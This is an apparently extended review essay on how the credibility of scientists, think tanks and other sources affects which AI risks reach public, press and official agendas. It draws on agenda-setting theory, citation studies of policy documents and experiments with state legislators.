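# How institutional credibility shapes which AI risks enter governance agendas

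## What it means for an AI risk to be on a governance agenda

A governance agenda is the set of problems that officials are actively considering at a given time. It shows in the hearings they hold, the summits they attend and the reports, bills and rules they write. Agenda-setting is the process by which a problem gains or loses the attention of the public, the press or officials. Officials give some risks from artificial intelligence (AI) more attention than others. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 684 US federal documents on AI, 332 mention security flaws in AI systems and 21 mention the concentration of power. Yet in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts placed the concentration of power among the five most severe of 24 AI risks.

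Part of the reason may be who raises each risk. Credibility is how much an audience believes a source because of who it is, before weighing what it says. A minister may take a warning more seriously from a Nobel laureate than from a tenants' association. But the laureate may also have better evidence, richer backers or luckier timing, and anyone who attributes the minister's response to credibility has to rule those out first.

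### The risks, and who raises them

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue that Peter Slattery and colleagues compiled from 74 earlier frameworks, sorts AI risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Most of these risks fall into four families. The first is present-day harms, which AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. The second is misuse, in which people use AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass manipulation. The third is social and economic risks, which develop more slowly and include concentrated power, inequality, worse jobs and environmental damage. The fourth is failures in the systems themselves, from unreliability to an AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans, is usually discussed as part of this fourth family. The wider term "existential risk" also covers a permanent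 loss of humanity's future. The families overlap. For example, a scammer who clones a voice is both misusing AI and causing present-day harm.

Several kinds of actor urge governments to address AI risks. Scientists draw on their research and reputation. Elite institutions are those whose standing influences officials, such as leading universities, national academies, major think tanks and the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Companies in general know things about the technology that governments do not, and they have a commercial stake in what governments decide. Civil society groups work outside government and business, where they campaign, do research or speak for affected people. States hear these arguments but also influence one another's agendas, since a government that hosts a summit helps choose what other governments will discuss. Some organisations also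 act as gatekeepers, meaning that others treat an issue as serious once these organisations take it up. Gatekeepers matter in the history of autonomous weapons.

### Four agendas, and what counts as entry

*The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) distinguishes two things commonly called "the agenda". The systemic agenda includes every controversy that a community considers a fit subject for politics. An institutional agenda, such as a legislative calendar or a court's docket, lists the concrete items that one body has scheduled for serious consideration. The systemic agenda can be divided into the public and press agendas, and the institutional agenda into the official and decision agendas.

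Fraud with cloned voices, for example, is on the public agenda when many people see it as a problem that politics should deal with. In the United States, researchers often measure this with Gallup's question about the most important problem facing the country. That is a demanding measure, because someone who worries a great deal about voice fraud may still answer "inflation". The fraud is on the press agenda when news outlets cover it steadily, and a single alarming story counts for little.

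The usual definition of the official agenda comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. The textbook chapter *Agendas and Agenda Setting* quotes him describing it as the list of subjects to which officials are "paying some serious attention". Voice fraud would enter this agenda through a hearing, a section in an official report, a session at a summit or a bill. This standard is easy to meet, since one legislator can introduce a bill that nobody else reads. Kingdon therefore distinguished a decision agenda, the smaller set of items on which officials are about to decide. Voice fraud reaches the decision agenda when a committee schedules a vote, an agency prepares a final rule or diplomats start to negotiate a text.

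Problems do not always reach these levels in order. *Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process* (Cobb, Ross and Ross, 1976) describes an "outside initiative" route, in which groups with little access to decision makers must win over the public before they can hope to reach officials. People with easier access can skip that stage, so a risk may be on the official agenda even if most voters have never heard of it. A risk that worries millions may also wait years for official attention. Cobb and Elder expected institutional agendas to lag behind public concern, and to lag further in periods of technological change, because officials have limited time and tend to give it to older items.

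Getting a risk onto the agenda is also far from passing a law about it. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews research which finds that advocates first have to join a problem to a proposal, and then somebody has to get the proposal past party leaders, vetoes and bargaining. A source with enough standing to get a hearing may have no influence over the vote, so evidence of its influence at one level should not be treated as evidence of its influence at another.

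### One chatbot, three problems

A frame is a way of describing a problem that implies its cause, who is responsible and what should be done. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, by Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, takes the idea from the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön, who describe policy frames as stories about what needs fixing and how to fix it. Suppose a US company releases a chatbot that writes working computer code, argues persuasively and sometimes gives false answers confidently. Three advocates could describe it to policymakers in Washington in three different ways.

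| Frame | What is wrong | Official responsible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer safety | The product gives a teenager dangerous medical advice | The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices | Warnings, age limits, penalties |
| National security | A foreign intelligence service uses it to write malicious code | The national security adviser, with the Commerce Department officials who license exports | Export controls, testing by security agencies |
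| Extinction | It is a step towards systems that their makers cannot control | No existing office has an obvious claim, so advocates turn to the president, who can negotiate with other governments | A halt, or strict international limits |

Officials would call different experts for each row, even though every row describes the same chatbot. A paediatrician, for example, would be more useful to the Federal Trade Commission than to an export-control office. Frames therefore matter to any account of credibility. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) argues that a frame can alter which actors appear to have a stake in an issue, relevant expertise or even formal authority over it. It identifies three frames in US debate: AI as a source of economic innovation, as an ethical problem and as a contest with China. These would favour an economist, a civil rights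 lawyer and a general, respectively.

Frames also leave issues out, which the political scientist Carol Bacchi calls silences. Ulnicane and colleagues adopt her advice to look for them. None of the rows in the table above mentions who owns the company, so the table lists no official to whom someone worried about concentrated power could write.

Advocates disagree about which AI risks matter and what governments should do about them. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifesto-style texts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with extinction risk, wants governments to halt AI development or regulate it strictly through international coordination. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as the danger and wants the technology to grow faster. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies harms to marginalised communities,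 wants those communities to have a say in the technology and the freedom to refuse harmful systems. The comparison covers only one text per camp, so it can show how far the demands differ, but not how many people share them or which officials listened.

### Why some problems get through

Kingdon set out an influential account of agenda setting in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Mucciaroni recounts that it drew on interviews with more than 240 participants in US federal policymaking, mainly in transport and health. Kingdon pictured three streams running through government at once. In the problem stream, officials come to see a situation as something they ought to fix, often after an accident or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists work up proposals and discard the impractical ones. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in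 public mood and pressure from interest groups. An issue has a chance to advance when the streams meet during a brief "policy window". A crisis may open one, as may a "policy entrepreneur", someone who has been waiting for an opening to push an issue. People can plainly think about the problems AI raises in more than one way, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis note that Kingdon designed the scheme for such ambiguous situations.

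Credibility plays a modest part in setting agendas. Signé describes later work by Åsa Knaggård on "problem brokers", people who persuade officials that something is a public problem without necessarily proposing a solution. They rely on credibility, but also on persistence, willingness and access to policymakers. Timing can matter more than any of these. A scientist may repeat a warning for years and get officials' attention only after something goes wrong. Disasters do not automatically open policy windows, however. In research by Thomas Birkland that Signé cites, their effect depends partly on whether organised groups are ready to use them.

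Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones put more weight on how people define an issue. They argue that specialists handle most issues out of public view (summarised in Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006, in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*). Where a single interest dominates, it holds a "policy monopoly", which is protected by a favourable image of the issue. Their example is civilian nuclear power, which a small policy community controlled while people linked it with economic progress and technical expertise. Opponents then linked it with danger and environmental damage, the monopoly began to collapse, and people who had previously stayed away felt qualified to intervene. Credibility does not automatically carry over when an issue is redefined. The nuclear engineers presumably knew as much physics as before, but the debate had moved to questions that physics alone could not answer.

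Some issues never reach open argument. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz called the process nondecision-making, and Cobb and Elder quote their definition, in which people with power can suffocate demands for change "before they are even voiced", keep them hidden, or kill them before they reach the place of decision. Even without a ban, officials may treat a subject as outside government's business, as many Americans long did with federal aid to education, or an established group may claim to speak for a weaker one and offer it a small concession. This makes research on AI risks difficult, because hearings and reports record the issues that got through. They contain little about complaints that people dropped because they expected nobody to listen, and that expectation may itself reflect their low standing.

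Experts have the most influence when officials are uncertain what to think. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, developed the idea of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and its remedies and whom policymakers consult. According to the *Introduction*, these networks explain cause and effect, help states identify their interests, frame the debate, propose policies and identify points for negotiation. A network that does all this has influence well before any vote. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that most later research focused narrowly on groups of scientists, although the concept covers professional networks in general. The broader reading makes more sense for AI, since lawyers, security officials and company engineers also form such networks.

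### Credibility and the things that travel with it

David Cash and colleagues (2003) argued in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* that scientific information is more likely to lead to action when its audience finds it salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the audience faces, credible if it rests on adequate evidence and argument, and legitimate if it comes from a process that treated opposing views and interests fairly. They also warned that efforts to improve one quality often damage another. For example, a panel of five eminent specialists may look highly credible but less legitimate to the people it excluded.

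Their "credible" describes the evidence, whereas credibility here describes the source. A famous researcher may have it and still be wrong, and an unknown one may lack it despite having excellent data. Legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to speak or decide, whether or not it is expert. People who lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm have every right to speak about it, even if they cannot explain the code. Many people would object to letting a company write its own rules, even though its chief scientist can explain the code. Access is the chance to put one's case to officials, in person or in writing. Money can secure it through lobbyists and well-staffed offices without making anybody more believable.

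Cobb and Elder listed several reasons why officials respond to some groups more than others. The official may owe the group something or belong to it. The group may have more resources or be too important to the economy to ignore. Or the public may hold its members in high esteem, as with doctors, lawyers and church leaders. Only esteem comes close to credibility, and in their account it works by giving the group greater access. Because credibility is sometimes how a group gains access, it is awkward to treat access merely as a rival explanation.

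In observational data, prestige occurs together with other sources of influence. A leading university has prestige, money, former students in government and, often, better research than its competitors. Schiff points out that actors focused on innovation and national security have both higher status and better access to government than civil society groups. If the issues these actors promote do well, status and access explain the result equally well. Scientists also earn part of their reputation by being right, which makes the effect of reputation harder to separate from the effect of good evidence. An official who defers to a respected scientist may be taking a sensible shortcut.

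Cause and effect can also run in both directions. Baumgartner and colleagues describe how US press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings on it all rose together in the late 1960s. Federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. They conclude that nobody can identify the primary cause among the three, since each fed the others. The same may happen with experts. Officials may invite a scientist who already agrees with them, and the invitation raises the scientist's standing. A later researcher then finds that a scientist of high standing gave evidence shortly before the government acted.

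Cobb and Elder's account of the movement against the Vietnam War is suggestive but inconclusive evidence that the messenger matters. Students, who had little political standing, started the movement and won little public support. Support grew once business groups, military leaders, clergy and senators joined. But casualties also mounted as the war continued, so the prominent newcomers may have persuaded the public, or events in the war may have persuaded both the newcomers and the public.

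### What a clean test would look like

A clean test would be to send officials the same message from different sources and measure what they do afterwards. For example, a national academy, an AI company, a civil liberties group and an unknown researcher could each agree to sign a copy of a two-page letter warning that a handful of companies could come to control the most capable AI, setting out the evidence and asking for a hearing. Researchers would randomly choose which of the four writes to each member of Congress. None of the four would telephone, donate or request a meeting, so access and money would stay as equal as the researchers could make them, and outside events would affect every group of members alike. The researchers would then track replies, questions in hearings, passages in official reports and bills over the next two years.

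The measurement has to continue that long because a polite reply takes an office almost no effort. Serious action is rarer, which makes differences between senders hard to detect. Congress has 535 voting members, so each sender would reach about 134. Suppose 2 per cent of those who hear from the unknown researcher go on to introduce a bill. The rate for the academy would have to be roughly 10 per cent for the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It could easily miss even a doubling. Staff in different offices also talk to one another, and one who has seen two copies of the letter could spoil the comparison.

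Changing the letterhead changes more than the sender's credibility. The company's name reminds a legislator of jobs in the district, and the civil liberties group's name may suggest a political party. A better experiment would keep the sender fixed and vary only what the letter discloses, such as whether a prize-winning scientist sits on the group's board. Staff could also rate the sender's expertise and fairness separately, to help distinguish credibility from legitimacy.

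In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, participants rated risks in anonymous rounds, partly to limit the effects of status. Their ranking of the concentration of power is therefore less open to influence from famous colleagues than one made in a panel discussion would be, although the experts had been reading those colleagues' work for years before the survey.

A single letter in an experiment of this kind cannot reproduce the standing that an institution builds over decades, and such experiments miss the complaints that people never send. Studies of real campaigns can capture more, but their findings are less certain. At a minimum, they need to show that the source spoke before officials acted, that no scandal or election explains the timing, and that a less prominent group making much the same case at the time made less progress.

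## How scientific standing turns into influence on policy documents

Official reports often list their references, and researchers can use these lists to study influence on a larger scale than any experiment with letters would allow. Many researchers use Overton, a database of documents from governments, think tanks and intergovernmental organisations (IGOs) such as the World Bank. Its software finds the research papers that each document cites.

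*Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) links 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations (IGOs) cited between 2015 and 2023 to the scientists who wrote them. IGOs cited only 0.71 per cent of all papers published since 2015. The findings fit a sequence in which a scientist publishes, an official body cites the work, and the scientist joins an advisory panel, after which more bodies cite the scientist's papers and do so sooner.

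### From a first citation to an advisory panel

Where a scientist publishes makes a large difference to whether IGOs cite the work. IGOs cited 6.9 per cent of the papers in *Nature*, about ten times the average. But they cited 24 per cent of those in *Environmental Research Letters*, which is much less famous, and 67.5 per cent of those in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Subject therefore seems to matter at least as much as prestige. The papers' own references also suggest this. IGOs cited 30 per cent of the papers that drew on more than eight works IGOs had cited before, but 0.25 per cent of those that drew on none.

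Once IGOs have cited a scientist, they are more likely to do so again. A paper's chance of being cited by an IGO exceeded 10 per cent if at least one of its authors had eight or more earlier papers that IGOs had cited. Asatani and colleagues see this as cumulative advantage, in which people who already have recognition receive more of it for work of similar quality. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern among scientists in 1968 and called it the Matthew effect. But the work may not be of similar quality, because a scientist who has written eight papers that were useful to the World Bank will probably write another useful one.

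Luck could also produce the pattern. Suppose two equally good researchers have one citation each, and the probability that each new citation goes to a given researcher equals that researcher's share of the citations so far. In the long run, there is a 50% chance that one of them will hold more than three-quarters of the citations. Someone who saw only the final totals could not tell that they began as equals.

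Asatani and colleagues tested how much an author's record adds by predicting how many of each country's papers IGOs would cite. If only the number of papers mattered, IGOs would have cited about 1,121 British papers. They cited 2,769, or 2.47 times as many. The ratio fell to 1.27 when the prediction accounted for the papers' journals, to 1.16 when it also accounted for their references, and to 1.07 when it also accounted for their authors' earlier citations. For China, the same steps raised the ratio from 0.37 to 0.61, 0.73 and then 0.84. Journals made the largest difference for both countries, although Asatani and colleagues call the authors' record decisive. The order of the steps affects this result, because well-known authors tend to publish in well-known journals, and any effect the two factors share is attributed to whichever is added first.

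The panel stage is easiest to see in climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) recruits scientists to review climate research for governments. Asatani and colleagues compared IPCC authors with a group they call policy-influential scientists. To identify this group, they divided the credit for each cited paper equally among its authors, ranked the authors by total credit, and counted down from the top until they had accounted for 30 per cent of the field's cited papers. In climate modelling, this took only 258 people, or 0.62 per cent of the field's cited authors. Of these, 97 had written for at least one of 12 IPCC reports published between 2011 and 2023.

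IGOs take one to two years on average to cite a paper for the first time, but in most fields they cited influential scientists' papers sooner. Covid-19 was the exception, because IGOs were quick to cite everybody's work. Influential scientists' papers also drew citations from 1.73 times as many IGOs as other cited papers did. The United Nations, the World Bank and the World Health Organization tended to cite a paper first, and smaller bodies followed. The smaller bodies may have copied references from the larger ones, or they may publish less often and so reach the same paper later.

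Asatani and colleagues did not follow individual scientists through these stages, so the order is partly a guess. Five of the 12 IPCC reports came out before 2015, when the citation count begins, so some scientists may have served on a panel before most of their counted citations appeared. The count also includes citations by the IPCC itself. IPCC authors help choose what their chapters cite, and they know their own groups' work best, so part of the link between panel service and influence may come from panel members citing themselves and their colleagues.

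### Pairing similar papers

Influential scientists might receive more citations simply because they study subjects that governments care about. To check this, Asatani and colleagues took 5,167 climate change papers with at least one influential author and searched 20 million other papers for those with the most similar abstracts. They used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and accepted a match only if the two lists had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (the maximum is 1). The matching paper also had to have no influential authors, share no authors with the original, and appear within a year of it. This produced 2,450 pairs.

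Policy documents cited 50.1 per cent of the papers by influential scientists and 28.1 per cent of similar papers by other scientists. Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships between leading scientists and policymakers at intergovernmental organisations may explain the gap. They conclude that professional stature increases the uptake of a scientist's work.

An abstract shows much more about a paper's subject than about its quality. Two papers on drought in the Sahel could have nearly identical abstracts even if one used 40 years of rainfall records and the other used five. An IPCC author who preferred the longer record would be choosing better evidence, but matching papers by abstract would still make the choice look like an advantage of standing.

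The papers may also differ in usefulness. Asatani and colleagues compared the vocabulary of climate-modelling papers and found that influential scientists wrote more about large sets of coordinated model runs and standard scenarios of future emissions. Phrases about biodiversity monitoring and the water needs of irrigation appeared only in other scientists' papers. Anyone projecting warming under several scenarios needs the model runs, regardless of who produced them.

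The comparison is also circular. The influential scientists qualified because IGOs had cited so many of their papers between 2015 and 2023, and the papers in the pairs come mostly from the same years. Even if IGOs cited papers at random, the scientists who happened to collect the most citations would probably show a higher citation rate than their matches. A fairer test would choose the scientists by their record up to, say, 2019 and compare only the papers they published afterwards.

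The 28.1 per cent is about 40 times the rate for science as a whole, although no one in the influential group wrote these papers. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that writing about a subject officials already follow matters more than being someone they already cite. Both papers in each pair have the same subject, so the test covers only whom officials cite after they have taken up a subject. It cannot show whether a prominent scientist could have persuaded them to take up one they were ignoring.

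### AI as a field without a centre

Asatani and colleagues sorted the cited papers into 23 fields. One of these, which they labelled "Data Science and AI", looks quite different from climate modelling.

| | Climate modelling | Data science and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that IGOs cited | 12,485 | 4,620 |
| Share of cited authors who account for 30 per cent of the cited work | 0.62% | 3.5% |
| Co-authorship among the 300 leading scientists | One large, closely connected group | No clear core |
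| IGOs that cite the research | A network centred on the IPCC and the United Nations | No dominant organisation |

Influence was more dispersed in AI than in climate research, but some of the difference may come from team size. Climate papers often have long author lists, which increase the total number of authors and so make any leading group look like a smaller fraction of it. Social science papers usually have fewer authors, which also leaves fewer links between researchers. The lack of a dominant organisation in AI does not depend on team size, and is consistent with a field in which no body yet had the role that the IPCC has for climate.

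The label is also broader than it sounds. The most distinctive words in these papers include "public", "digital", "smart" and "platform", and the leading authors include specialists in digital government, online work and data ethics. Researchers who study how smart cities use data have little reason to write papers with researchers who study delivery drivers. The figures therefore cover present-day harms and social change better than they cover AI-assisted cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. They stop in 2023, when many governments were only beginning to consider those risks.

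Official scientific panels on AI, such as the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations panel, are newer still. If citations accumulate in AI as they seem to in climate science, the first appointments could matter for a long time. A specialist in biological weapons who joins a panel in its first year meets the officials who will draft later documents, and those officials learn where to find research on the subject. A specialist in workplace surveillance who narrowly misses a place gets neither benefit, and the gap between the two may widen even if they are equally good. Early luck counts most, as in the example of the two researchers, because there are few earlier citations to outweigh it.

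The absence of an established group could also make it easier for newcomers to be cited. An official drafting a report on AI in 2023 had no list of scientists whom every other IGO already cited, so an unfamiliar researcher was at less of a disadvantage. But officials who cannot judge researchers by their record in policy may rely instead on a Turing Award, a famous university or a job at a leading AI company. Citation counts cannot yet show which tendency is stronger. According to Asatani and colleagues, a tight network can give governments clear advice quickly but may overlook emerging problems, while a dispersed one brings in more perspectives but takes longer to reach a conclusion.

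### Whose evidence crosses borders

A scientist's standing also depends on where they work. *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources* (Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger, 2026) analysed 1.2 million government documents published between 2000 and 2024, separating references to research papers from references to policy documents (reports by governments, IGOs and think tanks). In documents from African governments, only 13.2 per cent of the policy references were to domestic sources. The figure was 73 per cent in the United Nations' Western European and Others Group, which includes Canada and Australia, even with the United States excluded.

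One report from Uganda's health ministry, for example, contains 218 policy references, including 38 to the World Bank, 29 to the International Monetary Fund and 14 to British sources, but hardly any to Ugandan ones. Citations in the other direction are rare. For 30 of the 185 countries, no foreign government cited any of their documents.

Scientific standing is only one possible reason. Officials can cite only reports that have been written and put online, and richer governments publish far more. The data include 110,409 documents from the United Kingdom but fewer than 10,000 from the whole of Africa, with 262 from Nigeria. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger also warn that the documents Overton finds from poorer countries may be those written for donors and other foreign readers. Reports for a domestic audience might cite more domestic work. The 13.2 per cent figure may therefore exaggerate how much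 African governments rely on outsiders.

The pattern is weaker for research papers. Most governments mainly cite papers with at least one foreign author, as expected when no single country produces most of the world's science. In the data, 43 per cent of papers had an author at an American institution. But the United States also produced about 45 per cent of the government documents, and American officials cite American researchers heavily, so the 43 per cent figure is weaker evidence of American influence abroad than it first appears.

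Governments tend to cite the same papers that scientists cite. The median paper cited by governments had received 13 times as many academic citations as comparable publications. Officials may be picking out good research, following academic fashion, or both. Academic citations are not a neutral test of quality, because papers that are already well cited tend to attract more citations.

When governments use foreign sources, they use mostly those from high-income countries in nearly every area of policy. If the drafters of African AI policies do the same, they may find it easier to document a risk that researchers in California have studied than one that mainly affects people in Lagos.

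### The organisations in between

AI policy documents show a similar concentration. Cabral and Salles-Filho (2024), in *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development*, used Overton to study these documents and the research they cite. The number of documents grew substantially from 2018, led by the United States, the European Union and intergovernmental organizations. The United States was also the main producer and funder of the cited research, though other countries of the Global North and China were prominent too. Most of the cited papers came from high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. This is consistent with the idea that prestige helps a paper reach officials, but these journals also choose papers for their importance, and Cabral and Salles-Filho did not set out to separate the effects of prestige and importance.

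Drafters of AI policy often encounter scientific research second-hand. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *How does scientific research influence policymaking?*, traced over 1.6 million links between research articles and nearly 10,000 AI policy documents. They called a link direct if the policy document cited the article itself, and indirect if it cited another policy document that had cited the article. They report that about 94 per cent of the links were indirect and that intergovernmental organisations were important intermediaries.

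The method makes a very high figure likely. A ministry that cites one IGO report with 300 references gains 300 indirect links at once, even if its staff read only the summary. Still, the result suggests another way that standing could lead to influence. The ministry may trust the IGO without asking who wrote the 300 papers, in which case a scientist needs to be credible only to the people who draft the IGO's report.

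Think tanks have a comparable position in the United States. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) examined 81,163 policy documents that American government bodies had cited between 1998 and 2021, of which 32,219 cited at least one scientific publication. Government bodies, Congress especially, turned most often to think tanks for the documents that cited science, and mainly to other parts of government for the rest. Since a document needed only one scientific reference to be counted as citing science, we can infer little from these results about how well think tanks used the research.

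Kim and colleagues found that think tanks that cited science in a larger share of their documents also received more citations from other think tanks. This held for left-leaning, right-leaning and non-ideological organisations, and after controlling for revenue, age, location and output. They describe these results as associations. Using science may earn a think tank respect that its revenue does not explain. Alternatively, the think tanks that use the most science may work on less divisive subjects, where citations are easier to get.

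Political sympathy also affects whose research gets cited. Congressional committees cited left-leaning think tanks more often when Democrats controlled the chamber, and right-leaning ones more often when Republicans did. If a researcher's findings on AI and cyberattacks reached Congress through a think tank with close ties to one party, an election could change how often committees cited them, even if the evidence and the researcher's reputation stayed the same. The data end in September 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a major subject in Washington, so they show how American government finds its science in general but provide little evidence about recent AI policy.

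### What reference lists leave out

*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Overton, a database of policy documents, detected scholarly references in 7.7 per cent of about 17.5 million documents. One document had 14,633 references. Citation studies therefore mostly cover long reports with bibliographies, and can miss short memos advising ministers on which risks to raise at a summit.

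Overton can also miss references to AI research. Murat and colleagues explain that it looks up each scholarly reference in Crossref, a registry that gives publications a permanent identifier. Many machine-learning papers appear as preprints or in conference proceedings that Crossref does not cover, and AI companies often publish safety findings as reports on their own websites. Journals such as *Nature* register everything they publish, so they may seem more prominent in AI policy documents partly because the software can recognise their papers.

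Citation counts also miss private advice. A scientist who advises a prime minister over dinner may do more to put a risk on the agenda than one with 50 citations. Officials are also influenced by things they read but never cite, such as newspaper articles, company briefings and emails from former colleagues. Because these routes depend heavily on whom an official knows and trusts, citation counts could underestimate the effect of scientific standing as easily as they exaggerate it.

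Drawing on Carol Weiss's studies of how policymakers use research, Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger point out that officials may cite evidence because their institution expects it and not because it shaped their thinking. For example, a minister might decide to fund tests of AI models after a conversation with a foreign counterpart, and then ask an aide to find supporting research. The aide would have good reason to choose a paper by a Nobel laureate, which is easy to find and awkward for opponents to dismiss. The database would not distinguish that citation from one that had changed the minister's mind.

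## Tests of what wins attention from lawmakers, the press and the public

Reference lists show which sources officials used after they had taken up a subject. To find out what makes officials take one up, researchers have emailed lawmakers, tracked their social media posts and identified who writes about AI in newspapers. Others have tested warnings on the public, whose worries may reach officials later. Nearly all of these studies compare statements about AI rather than the people or organizations making them.

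### An email to every state legislator

The best experimental evidence from officials dates from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank to send each of more than 7,300 US state legislative offices one of six emails about AI policy, chosen at random.

The six emails combined three kinds of content with two frames. Some told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave neutral information with a fact sheet. The control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The frame stressed either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical implications. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by clicks on links to further material, and by registration for and attendance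 at a webinar for legislators that December.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent compared with the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so the absolute change could be small. If 5 per cent of offices had engaged with the control emails, for example, the rates would have been 6.4 per cent for expert information and 6.7 per cent for stories. Each kind of content went to roughly 2,400 offices, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points could easily be chance. Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories worked as well as expert information, even in a technical field.

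Schiff and Schiff also report that the ethical frame did as well as the economic one, regardless of political party. Offices were more likely to engage if their state had not yet legislated on AI or if their legislature had more staff and resources. Advocates who rely on email will therefore have the most trouble reaching understaffed legislatures, which may have the greatest need for outside information.

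The sender was the same in every version, so the experiment tests the effect of content, not the credibility of the source. It cannot show whether the same story would have received more clicks if a university, an AI company or a tenants' association had sent it. The control emails gave the most information about the sender and did worst, which may suggest that credentials alone do not interest a busy office. But the comparison is uneven, because a think tank's home page is less interesting than an account of a wrongful arrest.

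A click also does not mean that lawmakers will hold a hearing. The person who clicked may have been an aide, and the experiment did not track whether the offices later introduced bills. It shows that both facts and stories can get a first look from officials.

### Whose advice each party wants

The emails led to a survey that did ask legislators about sources. Starting in December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff invited 7,355 state legislators to take part (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026). They received 129 responses from 44 states, a rate of just under 2 per cent. Republicans made up 65 per cent of respondents, against 54 per cent of all state legislators.

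Respondents ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. The groups were companies, academics and think tanks, civil society, the public, the federal government, international bodies and the media. The parties differed most over companies, which Republicans ranked a standard deviation higher than Democrats. Republicans also gave more weight to the public. Democrats gave more to international bodies and academics and, less certainly, to the federal government.

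Academics came closest to being acceptable to both parties. On AI policy in general, they ranked second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans. Both parties ranked them second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competition. A professor warning about biased algorithms would therefore have initially received a similar hearing from both parties, while a warning from the United Nations would have carried more weight with Democrats.

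These answers probably overstate academics' standing with legislators, because those who complete a university survey about AI are likely to respect universities more than the 98 per cent who ignored it. With only about 43 Democrats in the sample, the survey could also have missed moderate differences between the parties. Legislators' answers may also differ from their votes, since someone who says that academics deserve a hearing may still side with an employer in the district.

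Jacobson and colleagues therefore looked at what happened when legislatures debated actual bills. Two cases from Colorado make a useful pair.

| | Insurance pricing, 2021 | Facial recognition, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses in favour | Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups | Six academics, among others |
| Witnesses against, or seeking major changes | Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce, two insurance agents | A security industry association and the facial recognition company Clearview AI |
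| Vote | Along party lines | Some Republicans in favour |

The academics may have made the second bill easier for Republicans to support. But the bills also differed in other ways, any of which could have divided the Republicans without the academics' involvement. The first regulated private insurers, while the second restricted police forces and public schools. Insurers had long experience of lobbying and a united position, but Clearview lacked both an established lobbying operation and consistent support from the agencies that used its products. An association of police chiefs even favoured a pause in buying them.

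In Idaho, an advocate with an obvious financial interest succeeded. A 2019 bill there concerned software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Such software threatens bail bond companies, which lose business when courts release people without bail. Jeff Clayton, who ran the companies' trade association, helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. The sponsor had first presented the software as a source of racial bias. When other legislators objected, supporters stressed the software's secrecy instead, and the sponsor dropped a requirement that it be free of bias. The Republican-dominated legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

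A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) also testified, describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The testimony interested legislators who had earlier opposed the bill. The ACLU is not an obvious authority for Idaho Republicans, so the local example probably did more to interest them than the organisation's name. That would fit the email experiment, in which a concrete story worked as well as expertise.

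Jacobson and colleagues argue that deference to academics was part of a brief period when the issue was not associated with either party. Bipartisan support weakened when bills focused on racial equity or imposed heavier duties on business, and lobbying later became better organised. Their study covered only bills that passed, so it missed those that partisan conflict killed. The survey and all four cases also predate ChatGPT, and the parties may now trust different experts.

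### Whether Congress follows the public

Legislators may take up a subject because voters are talking about it, even without an expert's prompting. To test this, Schiff collected 4,895,518 public posts from Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. All were from 2017 to 2019. Schiff then used lists of keywords to identify the items that mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition.

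The main difficulty is that all three groups may talk more about AI at about the same time. Vector autoregression is a statistical method for working out which of them tends to move first. It uses past values of every series to forecast the next value of each. The equation for Congress looks like this:

C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + c₁P(t−1) + c₂P(t−2) + d₁N(t−1) + d₂N(t−2) + error

Here C, P and N are the numbers of items from Congress, the public and the newspaper, and t is the week. The two C terms on the right allow for momentum, since members who posted about AI last week may well do so again this week. If the P terms still improve the forecast, public attention helps predict what Congress will do next. Matching equations forecast P and N, so the method can detect influence in any direction.

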